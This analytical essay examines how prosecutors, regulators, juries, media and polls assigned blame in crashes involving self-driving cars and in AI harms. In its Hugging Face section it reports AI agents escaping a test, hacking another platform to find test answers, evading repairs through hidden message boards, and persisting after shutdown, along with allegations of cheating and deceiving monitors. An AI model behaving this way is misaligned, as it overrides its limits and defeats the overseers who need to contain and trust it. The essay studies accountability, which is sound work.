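After a real crash, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, regulators can suspend permits, juries award damages and editors write headlines. These decisions have consequences, so in one way they are better evidence of how people judge the harm than survey ratings are. But officials can only use the powers they have. Prosecutors can't charge a car, so the lack of a charge doesn't show that anyone thought the car was blameless. The well-documented cases are also few, involve different companies and drew heavy publicity, so the response to an ordinary crash might be quite different.

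### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her previous positions each time, so it never predicted her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent only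 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for a second. Uber had built in this delay in case of a false alarm and to let the driver take over. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

Prosecutors dealt with the company and the driver separately. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so another county's attorney, Polk, reviewed the case. In a one-page letter, she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She recommended that an expert work out what the driver "would or should have seen". In the Path Model's terms, this is a question about capacity, and Polk raised it only about the driver.

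Local prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor described a careless accident, telling the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer pointed to the company's conduct, replying that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee and a crash was only a matter of time (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

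The NTSB's findings support both descriptions. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or soften it. But about five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown drivers using their phones. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking because their radar could interfere with the self-driving system. Those features might have prevented the crash. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its drivers had reported people crossing in the middle of the block.

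The NTSB nevertheless named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as a contributing factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Visual Expert calls this conclusion surprising, given the NTSB's own findings that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and that distraction like Vasquez's is a typical result.

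The agency says that it does not assign blame, though, and "probable cause" may sound more like a verdict than it is. Its recommendations went to regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and none concerned Vasquez. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). The investigators seem to have attributed the death mainly to the company's conduct, even though their formal finding pointed to the driver.

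Hardly anyone seems to have judged the Uber crash as the car's own act. A human driver who had Herzberg in view for more than five seconds and didn't brake would have had to explain why. The NTSB instead treated the software's mistakes as failures to be expected from a system still in development, and asked why Uber hadn't prepared for them. Uber treated them as defects and fixed them. In its simulation of the same crash, the updated software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

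The criminal case fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more when a human and a machine both make mistakes. It also resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had more chance to prevent the death than the term usually implies. But Arizona's governor also suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, long before the investigation was complete. A suspension that early could be a judgment of the company or only a precaution against a product that might be faulty.

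### The Cruise crash and what the company left out

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 had much worse consequences for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, although a human driver had started it. A Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The driver of the Nissan fled. Police concluded that this driver was "most at fault", according to Luu's published notes on Cruise's inquiry into its handling of the crash.

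The law firm Quinn Emanuel conducted the inquiry, and Cruise (2024) filed its report with a California regulator. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff who briefed officials that day meant to rely on a full video to show what had happened. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety.

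The table separates responses to the crash from responses to the missing information.

| Response | Main ground |
|---|---|
| Police cited the Nissan's driver and the pedestrian | The crash |
| NHTSA investigated this crash and three other events involving pedestrians | The crash |
| Cruise recalled 950 driving systems | The crash |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit | Missing information, according to the inquiry |
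| NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million | Missing information |
| Federal prosecutors charged Cruise, which paid $500,000 | Missing information |

The crash led to an investigation and a recall, much as a defect in any other car might. *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* describes both fines, which were for what the company did after the crash, not for hitting or dragging the woman. Similarly, a driver who leaves the scene of a crash that injured somebody commits a crime even if they did nothing wrong in the crash itself.

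The DMV's suspension of Cruise's permit is harder to classify, because it may have been a response to the crash, to Cruise's incomplete disclosure, or to both. Quinn Emanuel called it a "self-inflicted wound", but Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, which interviewed no regulators and did not assess whether the cars were safe. The DMV also complained that the car had increased the risk of further injury by pulling over. Cruise had left out the dragging, the part of the crash its own car was responsible for, so nobody can be sure how the DMV would have reacted to full disclosure. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, but the DMV didn't suspend the permit until 24 October, after several exchanges about what the company had shown it. If the dragging alone had been enough, the DMV would probably have acted sooner.

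Officials and investigators also asked about Cruise's intentions, though they had no reason to ask about the car's. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had not deliberately misled regulators. The law firm instead blamed failed leadership, poor coordination and mistakes in judgment, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company's intent evidently matters a great deal, even when people treat its machine as merely faulty.

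The public's reaction is less well documented. Cruise's leaders spent the first night trying to correct news reports that their car had caused the collision, and one wrote that "we are under siege". Their reaction shows how they saw the coverage, but it doesn't tell us what readers thought. Fortune (2024) reports that the crash triggered a purge of Cruise's leadership and the loss of about a quarter of its workforce, while General Motors scaled back its plans for self-driving cars.

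### How a jury divided the fault in Benavides v. Tesla

Arizona's prosecutors could only choose whether to charge Uber, while a civil jury can assign a company a percentage of the fault. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault for a death between a distracted driver and Tesla, whose software was helping him drive.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

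In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% liable for an Autopilot crash, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, was about $43 million of about $129 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish wrongdoing.

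Jurors held the driver mostly responsible, which again fits the experiments on shared control. But more than four-fifths of what they ordered Tesla to pay was punitive damages. This is strong evidence that they judged the company's conduct and did not see the death only as a driver's mistake or a software fault. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says the jurors weighed how the company had marketed Autopilot against what the system actually did.

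According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians. Someone who blamed the car itself might consider this strong evidence against it, but jurors could only assign fault to people and companies, so the verdict can't show whether any of them saw the crash as the car's act.

Some of the punishment might also reflect how Tesla handled the evidence. An independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims' side did not exist, and the judge later sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations. If the missing data influenced jurors, part of the award was, like the reaction to Cruise's omissions, a response to how the company handled information more than to the crash itself.

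The verdict could still be overturned. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla that July, after which the court listed the case as pending. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the group argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company with a third of the fault could still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The group's more important claim is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would impose a duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard.

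Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. The $200 million punitive award is about 1.6 times the full compensatory damages but 4.7 times Tesla's share. If the court took "net" to mean only that share, the limit would be about $129 million.

Criminal cases have been less likely to target the company. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a driver with vehicular manslaughter after his Tesla, on Autopilot, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. According to NHPR, this was apparently the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system. Investigators may also conclude that the automation was not in control. After a fatal crash into a family's home in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all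 the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### Waymo's mistakes and recalls

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without drivers, so nobody in the car can be blamed for the driving. Regulators and the company have mostly treated the taxis' driving errors as faults to repair.

In the clearest example, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, in April 2026. Waymo's explanation, reported in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026), was that the car detected the water and identified that it might be too deep, but only slowed down and kept going. A human who did that would seem reckless. Waymo started work on a fix and stopped serving many of the roads most likely to flood. It also recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several such incidents. Engineers could tell from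 what the car had detected where to look for the fault, and nobody seems to have used that information to condemn the car.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a recall is the normal legal remedy for a vehicle defect. NHTSA officials would have had to treat the car's behavior as a defect even if they privately thought it was reckless.

After its taxis drove past school buses that were stopped with their lights flashing, Waymo recalled more than 2,800 vehicles and said it had finished updating their software in November 2025. NHTSA says most of the incidents appear to have happened after the update, and it is reviewing whether the fix worked. The same failure now looks less like bad luck and more like company conduct, since Waymo knew about the problem and kept its taxis on the road. Waymo's cars also entered closed construction zones at least 13 times within five weeks in spring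 2026. Waymo was more cautious about that problem and restricted driving on freeways while it worked on it.

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo defended the car as one might defend a careful driver, saying that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed.

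Waymo taxis have also killed pets, including a San Francisco shop's cat. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents, including failures to yield to pedestrians. Officials in Austin, Texas, complained that the taxis had obstructed emergency crews, including during the response to a mass shooting. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Politicians have aimed their proposals at the company. A failed Arizona bill would have made companies report near misses, and Los Angeles officials have reportedly backed penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews.

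During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people set several Waymo taxis on fire. The fires are weak evidence of how people judge a crash, though they may resemble punishment of a machine. No Waymo crash had set off the protests, and the taxis were convenient, expensive targets with nobody inside to object.

### Headlines, and the comparison with human drivers

In several serious crashes in the summer of 2026, the Waymo car seems to have done nothing wrong. Waymo says that on 26 July a car hit a woman pushing a cart across a street in Los Angeles, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo taxi. Police were still investigating the cause when the story appeared. Two of the headlines left out the fact that a different car had hit her: ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) and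 *Woman Critically Injured in Crash Involving Waymo Vehicle* (2026).

The same month, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo taxi. The Machine Record, an online database, titled its entry *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, which leads with the taxi and omits the car. Some coverage is more careful. When a car rear-ended a Waymo taxi in Denver in August, Metzger (2026) used the headline *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. Police cited the human driver for following too closely.

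Editors may name Waymo in a headline because they expect readers to be curious about driverless cars, just as they might mention that a crash involved a celebrity. Such a headline doesn't necessarily blame the company, but it could still make readers stricter, as mentioning programmers did in Chen and Xie's experiment, because readers see the company's name before they learn who hit whom.

It is hard to say whether these crashes were treated more harshly than equally serious ones with human drivers, though Herzberg's death clearly got more attention than most. Drivers in the United States killed more than 6,000 pedestrians in 2018, and very few of those deaths led to a full NTSB investigation and a public vote on the cause, as hers did. But hers was the first death of its kind, and investigators might have given any new technology the same attention.

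Penalties are even harder to compare. In San Francisco, the human driver was most at fault but Cruise suffered the best-known consequences, perhaps because the driver had fled and Cruise had withheld information. Vasquez's probation came from a plea agreement in a single case, so it can't show whether courts are lenient or strict with people who supervise automation. A fair comparison would match many crashes by injury, place and the driver's behaviour, then count the articles, charges and fines that followed each. It would also have to analyse each company separately, because the public might be more forgiving of a company that has disclosed its mistakes than of one with Cruise's record.

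### Giving a ticket to a car with no driver

Minor traffic violations are far more common than deaths and get much less publicity, but they have exposed a gap in the law. California's rules on moving violations applied only to human drivers, so police could give a driverless car a parking ticket but not a ticket for an illegal turn. According to AutoSpies, an officer in San Bruno watched a Waymo taxi make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and could not ticket anyone.

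Since 1 July 2026, a California officer who sees a self-driving car commit a traffic violation has been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains the procedure. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to someone the company has sent to the scene, and can also tell the car's remote operator that it is coming. The manufacturer must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as potentially dangerous. If the company misses the deadline, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

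The notices only partly resemble the consequences that human drivers face, though Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* describes them as mirroring those consequences. A speeding driver usually pays a fine, whether or not anyone can find out why they were speeding. According to The Washington Times (2026), the DMV investigates after a notice and decides what, if anything, the company must fix, and it may restrict or withdraw the permit if the company can't do so. The DMV's instructions to manufacturers mention no fine for the violation itself.

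The notice combines all three ways of judging a harm. An officer reports what the car did, much as they would report a driver, and can mark its "driving behavior" as dangerous. The DMV then looks for a fault, as it would after a malfunction, and holds the company responsible for repairing it. If a Waymo taxi made the same U-turn in San Bruno today, the officer could issue a notice, but the taxi could keep carrying passengers while the company and the DMV investigated the cause.

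## How harms by chatbots, image generators and AI agents were received

If people ever judge AI harms as acts rather than accidents, they should do so most readily with chatbots and AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little human direction). A chatbot talks in whole sentences, and an agent writes out plans and then follows them, whereas a driverless car gives no reasons for what it does.

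### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI models for hacking ability when they got out of their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports an allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected nothing else its customers use.

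That is modest damage for an event that drew in the US Senate, a federal agency and a coalition of states. If people judged AI harms only by their outcomes, few outside the industry would have paid much attention. People may have been reacting to what such agents could do next time. That is still a concern about damage, but Hidalgo and colleagues' outcome principle covers only damage that has already happened.

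### "Rogue", "misaligned" and "no malicious intent"

Much of the coverage called the agents "rogue". CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) puts the word in quotation marks, but the Deccan Chronicle's headline for Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) uses it as a plain description.

OpenAI's wording varied. In July, Common Dreams reports, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", which sounds like an accident. In August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the models' behaviour "misaligned", the industry's word for a system that pursues something its makers or users didn't want. It also warned that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This is close to describing the intrusion as the agents'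 own act, though OpenAI also admitted several failures of its own in the post.

People used the phrase "no malicious intent" to excuse both OpenAI and its models. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it of OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had said much the same of its models, and a Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Delangue's statement clears the company of planning a hack, while the statements about the AI assume that a machine can have motives.

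Neither statement makes the intrusion an accident. A student who breaks into a school office to copy the exam answers also acts on purpose, without any malice toward the school. In the Path Model, a lack of malice affects how good the reasons were, not whether the act was intentional.

Fortune went further and said that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". OpenAI's later post makes this claim hard to defend, because it quotes the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face and that this was "potentially outside intended scope". Another called the other agents' actions "clearly unethical" and declined to join in. This doesn't prove that the agents knew anything in the way a person does. But Stuart and Kneer's participants judged a robot mostly by what it knew, so people who read these passages would probably judge the agents more harshly than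 people who read Fortune's account.

### Whether these words hide management's choices

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject this way of talking. They argue that a model's outputs reflect no intent or knowledge of its own and result from human decisions. They would call the intrusion a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held responsible. Their main evidence is a 64-day sequence of events, drawn largely from OpenAI's own disclosures.

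| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led staff to the message board | Staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Another alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal system | Made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
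| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led OpenAI to confirm that its models were responsible | Shut down the research models on 23 July, but found a copy still running on 29 July |

The decision to resume the tests is the most damaging entry, because the intrusion began three days later. OpenAI accepts that it restarted them and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. But it says the leaders who handled the problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the message board was, although another team had seen activity on it in May. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are right that OpenAI "chose" to resume, but if OpenAI's account is right, the decision would be careless rather than reckless, because the people who made it didn't know everything their colleagues knew.

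OpenAI's own account suggests that it could have prevented the intrusion. It had software that monitors models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face. In later tests, it also found that the instructions and software it uses in the public ChatGPT could make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. These admissions support Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues better than arguments about the word "rogue" do.

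Others made the same complaint within days of OpenAI's first announcement. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel paraphrases the company's message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, calls OpenAI "completely reckless" for loosening restrictions on the models without watching the models closely. Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, also sees a commercial advantage for OpenAI, which could show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible.

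It is less clear that calling an agent "rogue" makes people excuse the company. Some officials have described AI as an agent and still blamed OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley wrote of "AI models going rogue" in the letter that opened his investigation of the company, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal complained in a single sentence about agents "going rogue" and about OpenAI limiting independent accountability. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) said that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model without reasonable controls, which likens the model to a dangerous animal and the company to its owner.

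Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues have a narrower and more convincing worry, that investigators who begin by asking why a model misbehaved will get lost in a technical puzzle and never ask who approved the restart. Early demands for information covered both the agents' behaviour and the companies' conduct. In *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, asks whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking and how it "rationalized" its behaviour. Helen Toner, a former board member, asks how AI companies use their own AI internally. An investigator who followed only Schulman's questions might learn a great deal about the agents without finding out anything about the managers.

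### The case that this was no ordinary safety failure

Many specialists think treating the intrusion as a conventional failure misses what was new about it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, tells policymakers to view it as a "clear warning shot" that AI systems are becoming more autonomous and harder to contain. The national security think tank CNAS (2026) sees a growing imbalance between what AI can do and how reliably people can control it. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the intrusion "an absolutely wild incident" and writes of the agents' "motivations".

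Their best argument is that the agents worked around the repairs, which an ordinary fault would not do. OpenAI's staff closed off one route and wiped the agents' message board while rebuilding the system. By 8 July the agents had made another board, and they then divided up the work among themselves. Engineers who expect an ordinary fault will fix it and switch the system back on, which is roughly what OpenAI did on 7 July. Judging the early warnings as a malfunction may therefore have contributed to the bad decision to restart, and a manager who thought the agents were trying to get out might have kept the tests switched off.

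The problem is also wider than one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents. In each, an agent escaped from a test, fabricated results or did something its users hadn't wanted. This suggests that better management at OpenAI would not have solved the whole problem, although several companies could have been careless in the same way.

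The two sides disagree less about OpenAI's responsibility than about the remedy. If the intrusion was a conventional failure, regulators can ask who ignored which alert and apply existing laws, but if the agents' behaviour was the new element, somebody also has to study the agents. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would be an odd request after an ordinary equipment failure. People can judge the agents' conduct as an act and still hold the company to account for it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues are right that humans set the goals and the limits, and a company that knows its agents will look for ways out has more reason to guard them.

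### What officials did

Most of the official inquiries that followed were still open when last reported. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is investigating several companies, including OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Hawley's questions, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes the states' joint demand.

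| Who | Latest reported step (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November | Xinhua |
| FTC | Confirmed its investigation on 30 September | Associated Press |
| Senator Hawley's subcommittee | Sent 16 questions, due by 1 October | Stanciuc |
| Senator Blumenthal | Requested answers by 24 September | Senator Blumenthal's office |
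| Alabama's attorney general | Announced a subpoena on 24 August | Alabama Attorney General's Office |
| Coalition of 15 states | Demanded transparency from OpenAI in August | Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office |
| Attorneys general of Montana and Florida | Had inquiries under way in early November | Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues |

Officials mostly asked about people. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the state subpoenaed the names of all employees who have ever raised a safety concern about any model test. In a letter published by Representative Casar's office, members of Congress ask about OpenAI's "potential negligence" and "culpability". Stanciuc reports that Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after OpenAI had detected the behaviour. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues single out the same decision.

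California's lawsuit describes OpenAI's models in the language of agency but accuses the company. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes the complaint as saying that OpenAI developed dangerous models that "cheat on tasks" and "attempt to deceive monitors". The state also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. As with Cruise, part of the case is about what the company told people afterwards. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

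These inquiries show that a vivid story about machines acting by themselves didn't distract officials from the company, at least in the first four months. Like the responses to car crashes, the inquiries can't show whether officials consider the machines blameless.

### Whom the public held responsible

In August 2026, the pollster YouGov asked the British public who is most responsible when an AI system being tested gains unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

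| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI | 56% |
| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

YouGov apparently didn't offer the AI itself as an answer. It doesn't appear in the results, and the listed shares add up to 99%, with a gap that rounding could easily explain. The poll therefore can't show whether people would have chosen the AI over the other answers. Some of the 14% who said they didn't know may have wanted to name it.

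The poll is more useful on whether people blame a company or its staff. Four times as many people chose the company as chose the engineers who ran the tests, although Elish's moral crumple zone would lead us to expect plenty of blame for the engineers. Even among the over-65s, who were the most inclined to blame individuals, only 21% did so. This may be because the question named no particular engineer, whereas Rafaela Vasquez was identified by name and was on video looking at her phone.

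YouGov also found that 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, while only 24% favoured industry self-regulation. Someone who thinks the AI chose to break in could agree with both majorities, since only the company can pay.

American focus groups give some idea of how the two judgments combine. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants had not heard of the intrusion, and many were horrified to learn of it. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and other stories in which machines turn on people, though the script they had just heard also mentioned Hollywood and science fiction. They also supported rules for companies, such as a duty to report incidents. But in an earlier round, before the script included Hugging Face, participants supported the same policies whether or not they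 worried about catastrophic risks. So the horror made the danger more believable, but people didn't need to see the AI as an agent to want limits on the company. The researchers were looking for messages that would win support for regulation, so these groups are a poor guide to what people would say unprompted.

### Deaths after conversations with chatbots

Companion chatbots seem even more like agents, because they tell users they care about them. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself in 2025. Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) mentions an allegation that ChatGPT "guided a teenager to suicide", using a verb that normally describes something a person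 does.

The parents nevertheless blamed the companies. Garcia's lawsuit faulted the product's design and a failure to warn families. A mother who testified to the Senate under the name Jane Doe said that Character.AI had been "marketed in the Apple Store as 'fun and safe'" for children of 12 and over (Senator Hawley's office, *ICYMI*, 2025). After the hearing, Hawley also blamed the companies, telling them that they seemed to have "a business model that sacrifices children for engagement" (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). He wrote to Altman that "your company's products are responsible" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony*, 2025).

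On this account, the chatbot's apparent personality is part of the company's conduct. The FTC opened an inquiry into seven companies in September 2025 and said that chatbots can "effectively mimic human characteristics, emotions, and intentions", according to CoinGeek. In a June 2026 complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office called ChatGPT a tool that "feigns human compassion" to collect children's data. It attributed the harm to OpenAI's motives, which it said were to make money and win the AI race. The office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harms they linked to ChatGPT, according to Boone. OpenAI said that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

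The companies didn't blame the machine either. In its formal answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and pointed to his misuse of the product. Character.AI's first defence was that its chatbots' words were protected speech, which didn't address the cause of death. OpenAI took roughly the opposite approach to the Hugging Face intrusion, stressing that no human had directed the agents. A chatbot always has a user whom the company can blame, whereas the agents at Hugging Face had no user outside OpenAI. Whether there is a human to blame therefore seems to affect companies' explanations as well as the public's.

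These cases don't rule out that bereaved parents are angry at the chatbot, because lawyers choose defendants and wording to fit the legal claim. In Qiao and colleagues' study, participants blamed an AI therapist as much as a human one. A survey could separate people's views of the chatbot from their views of its maker, which isn't possible from the public record of these cases.

### The Grok images

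At the start of 2026, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, at the request of users on the social network X. More parties could be blamed than in most cases: the users, Grok itself, and xAI, which allowed Grok to make the images.

Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers about the scandal from 1,087 American adults in March and April. The largest group, 34%, expressed outrage and disgust, and the survey found the responses more viscerally negative than those on any other topic. Many people blamed Musk personally. Another 13% had never heard of the scandal.

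People who named Musk in their own words are better evidence for the company-conduct view than people who ticked a box for a company. The question's wording partly discouraged this answer, since it said that Grok had "created and then publicly shared" the images and didn't mention the users. But it also called Grok "Elon Musk's artificial intelligence chatbot", and the previous question had asked what people thought of Musk owning it, so people looking for someone to blame would easily have thought of him. The survey report also doesn't say how many blamed Musk, Grok or the users, so it is unclear which of them people blamed most.

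The outrage over Grok's pictures doesn't contradict the algorithmic outrage deficit, because nobody asked a comparable group about a human who had made the same pictures. Bigman and colleagues found that a company's reputation affected how angry participants were at its algorithm, so strong anger might even be expected here, since many Americans already had firm opinions of Musk. Slingshot Strategies found that people's view of Grok depended more on how they felt about its owner than on the product.

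### A poll question that would separate the views

Both polls skipped the question of what kind of event people thought had occurred. A pollster could ask it directly, with the first three answers in random order:

"An AI system that a company was testing broke into another company's computers. Which comes closest to your view of the main reason?"

- The AI chose to do something it should not have done.
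- The AI or its safeguards malfunctioned.
- The people running the company made bad decisions.
- Don't know.

The next question would repeat YouGov's, with "the AI system itself" added to the list. People who said that the AI chose to break in and then held it most responsible would be judging the intrusion as the AI's act. If they mostly named the company instead, seeing the AI as an agent would not be enough to make people blame it. People who said that the AI malfunctioned could still name the company, and would then be judging the intrusion as an accident caused by carelessness.

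The same poll could test the complaint about "rogue" agents. A random half of the sample would read that "a rogue AI agent" had broken in, and the rest would read the neutral wording above. If the word "rogue" shields companies from blame, fewer people in the first group should hold the company most responsible. With about 1,100 people in each group, the poll would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 56% to 50%.

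## Which liability rules follow from treating AI as a product, an employee or a person

Suppose an architecture firm pays a records company to store its drawings. An employee of the records company tells an AI agent, which the company licenses from a developer, to free up storage space. The agent deletes the drawings, nobody has kept a backup, and the architects spend $100,000 redrawing them.

Whether they can recover that money, and from whom, depends on whether a court treats the agent as a product, an employee or a person. Each way of judging a harm has a rough counterpart in law.

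| How someone judges the deletion | Matching rule | What the architects must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an accident | Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the loss | The developer |
| As company conduct | Negligence | A company took less care than a reasonable one would have, and this caused the loss | The careless company, or both companies in shares |
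| As an employee's act | Vicarious liability | The agent did something that would be a wrong if a human employee had done it at work | The records company |
| As a person's act | Liability of the AI itself | The agent was at fault | The AI, if it has money or insurance |

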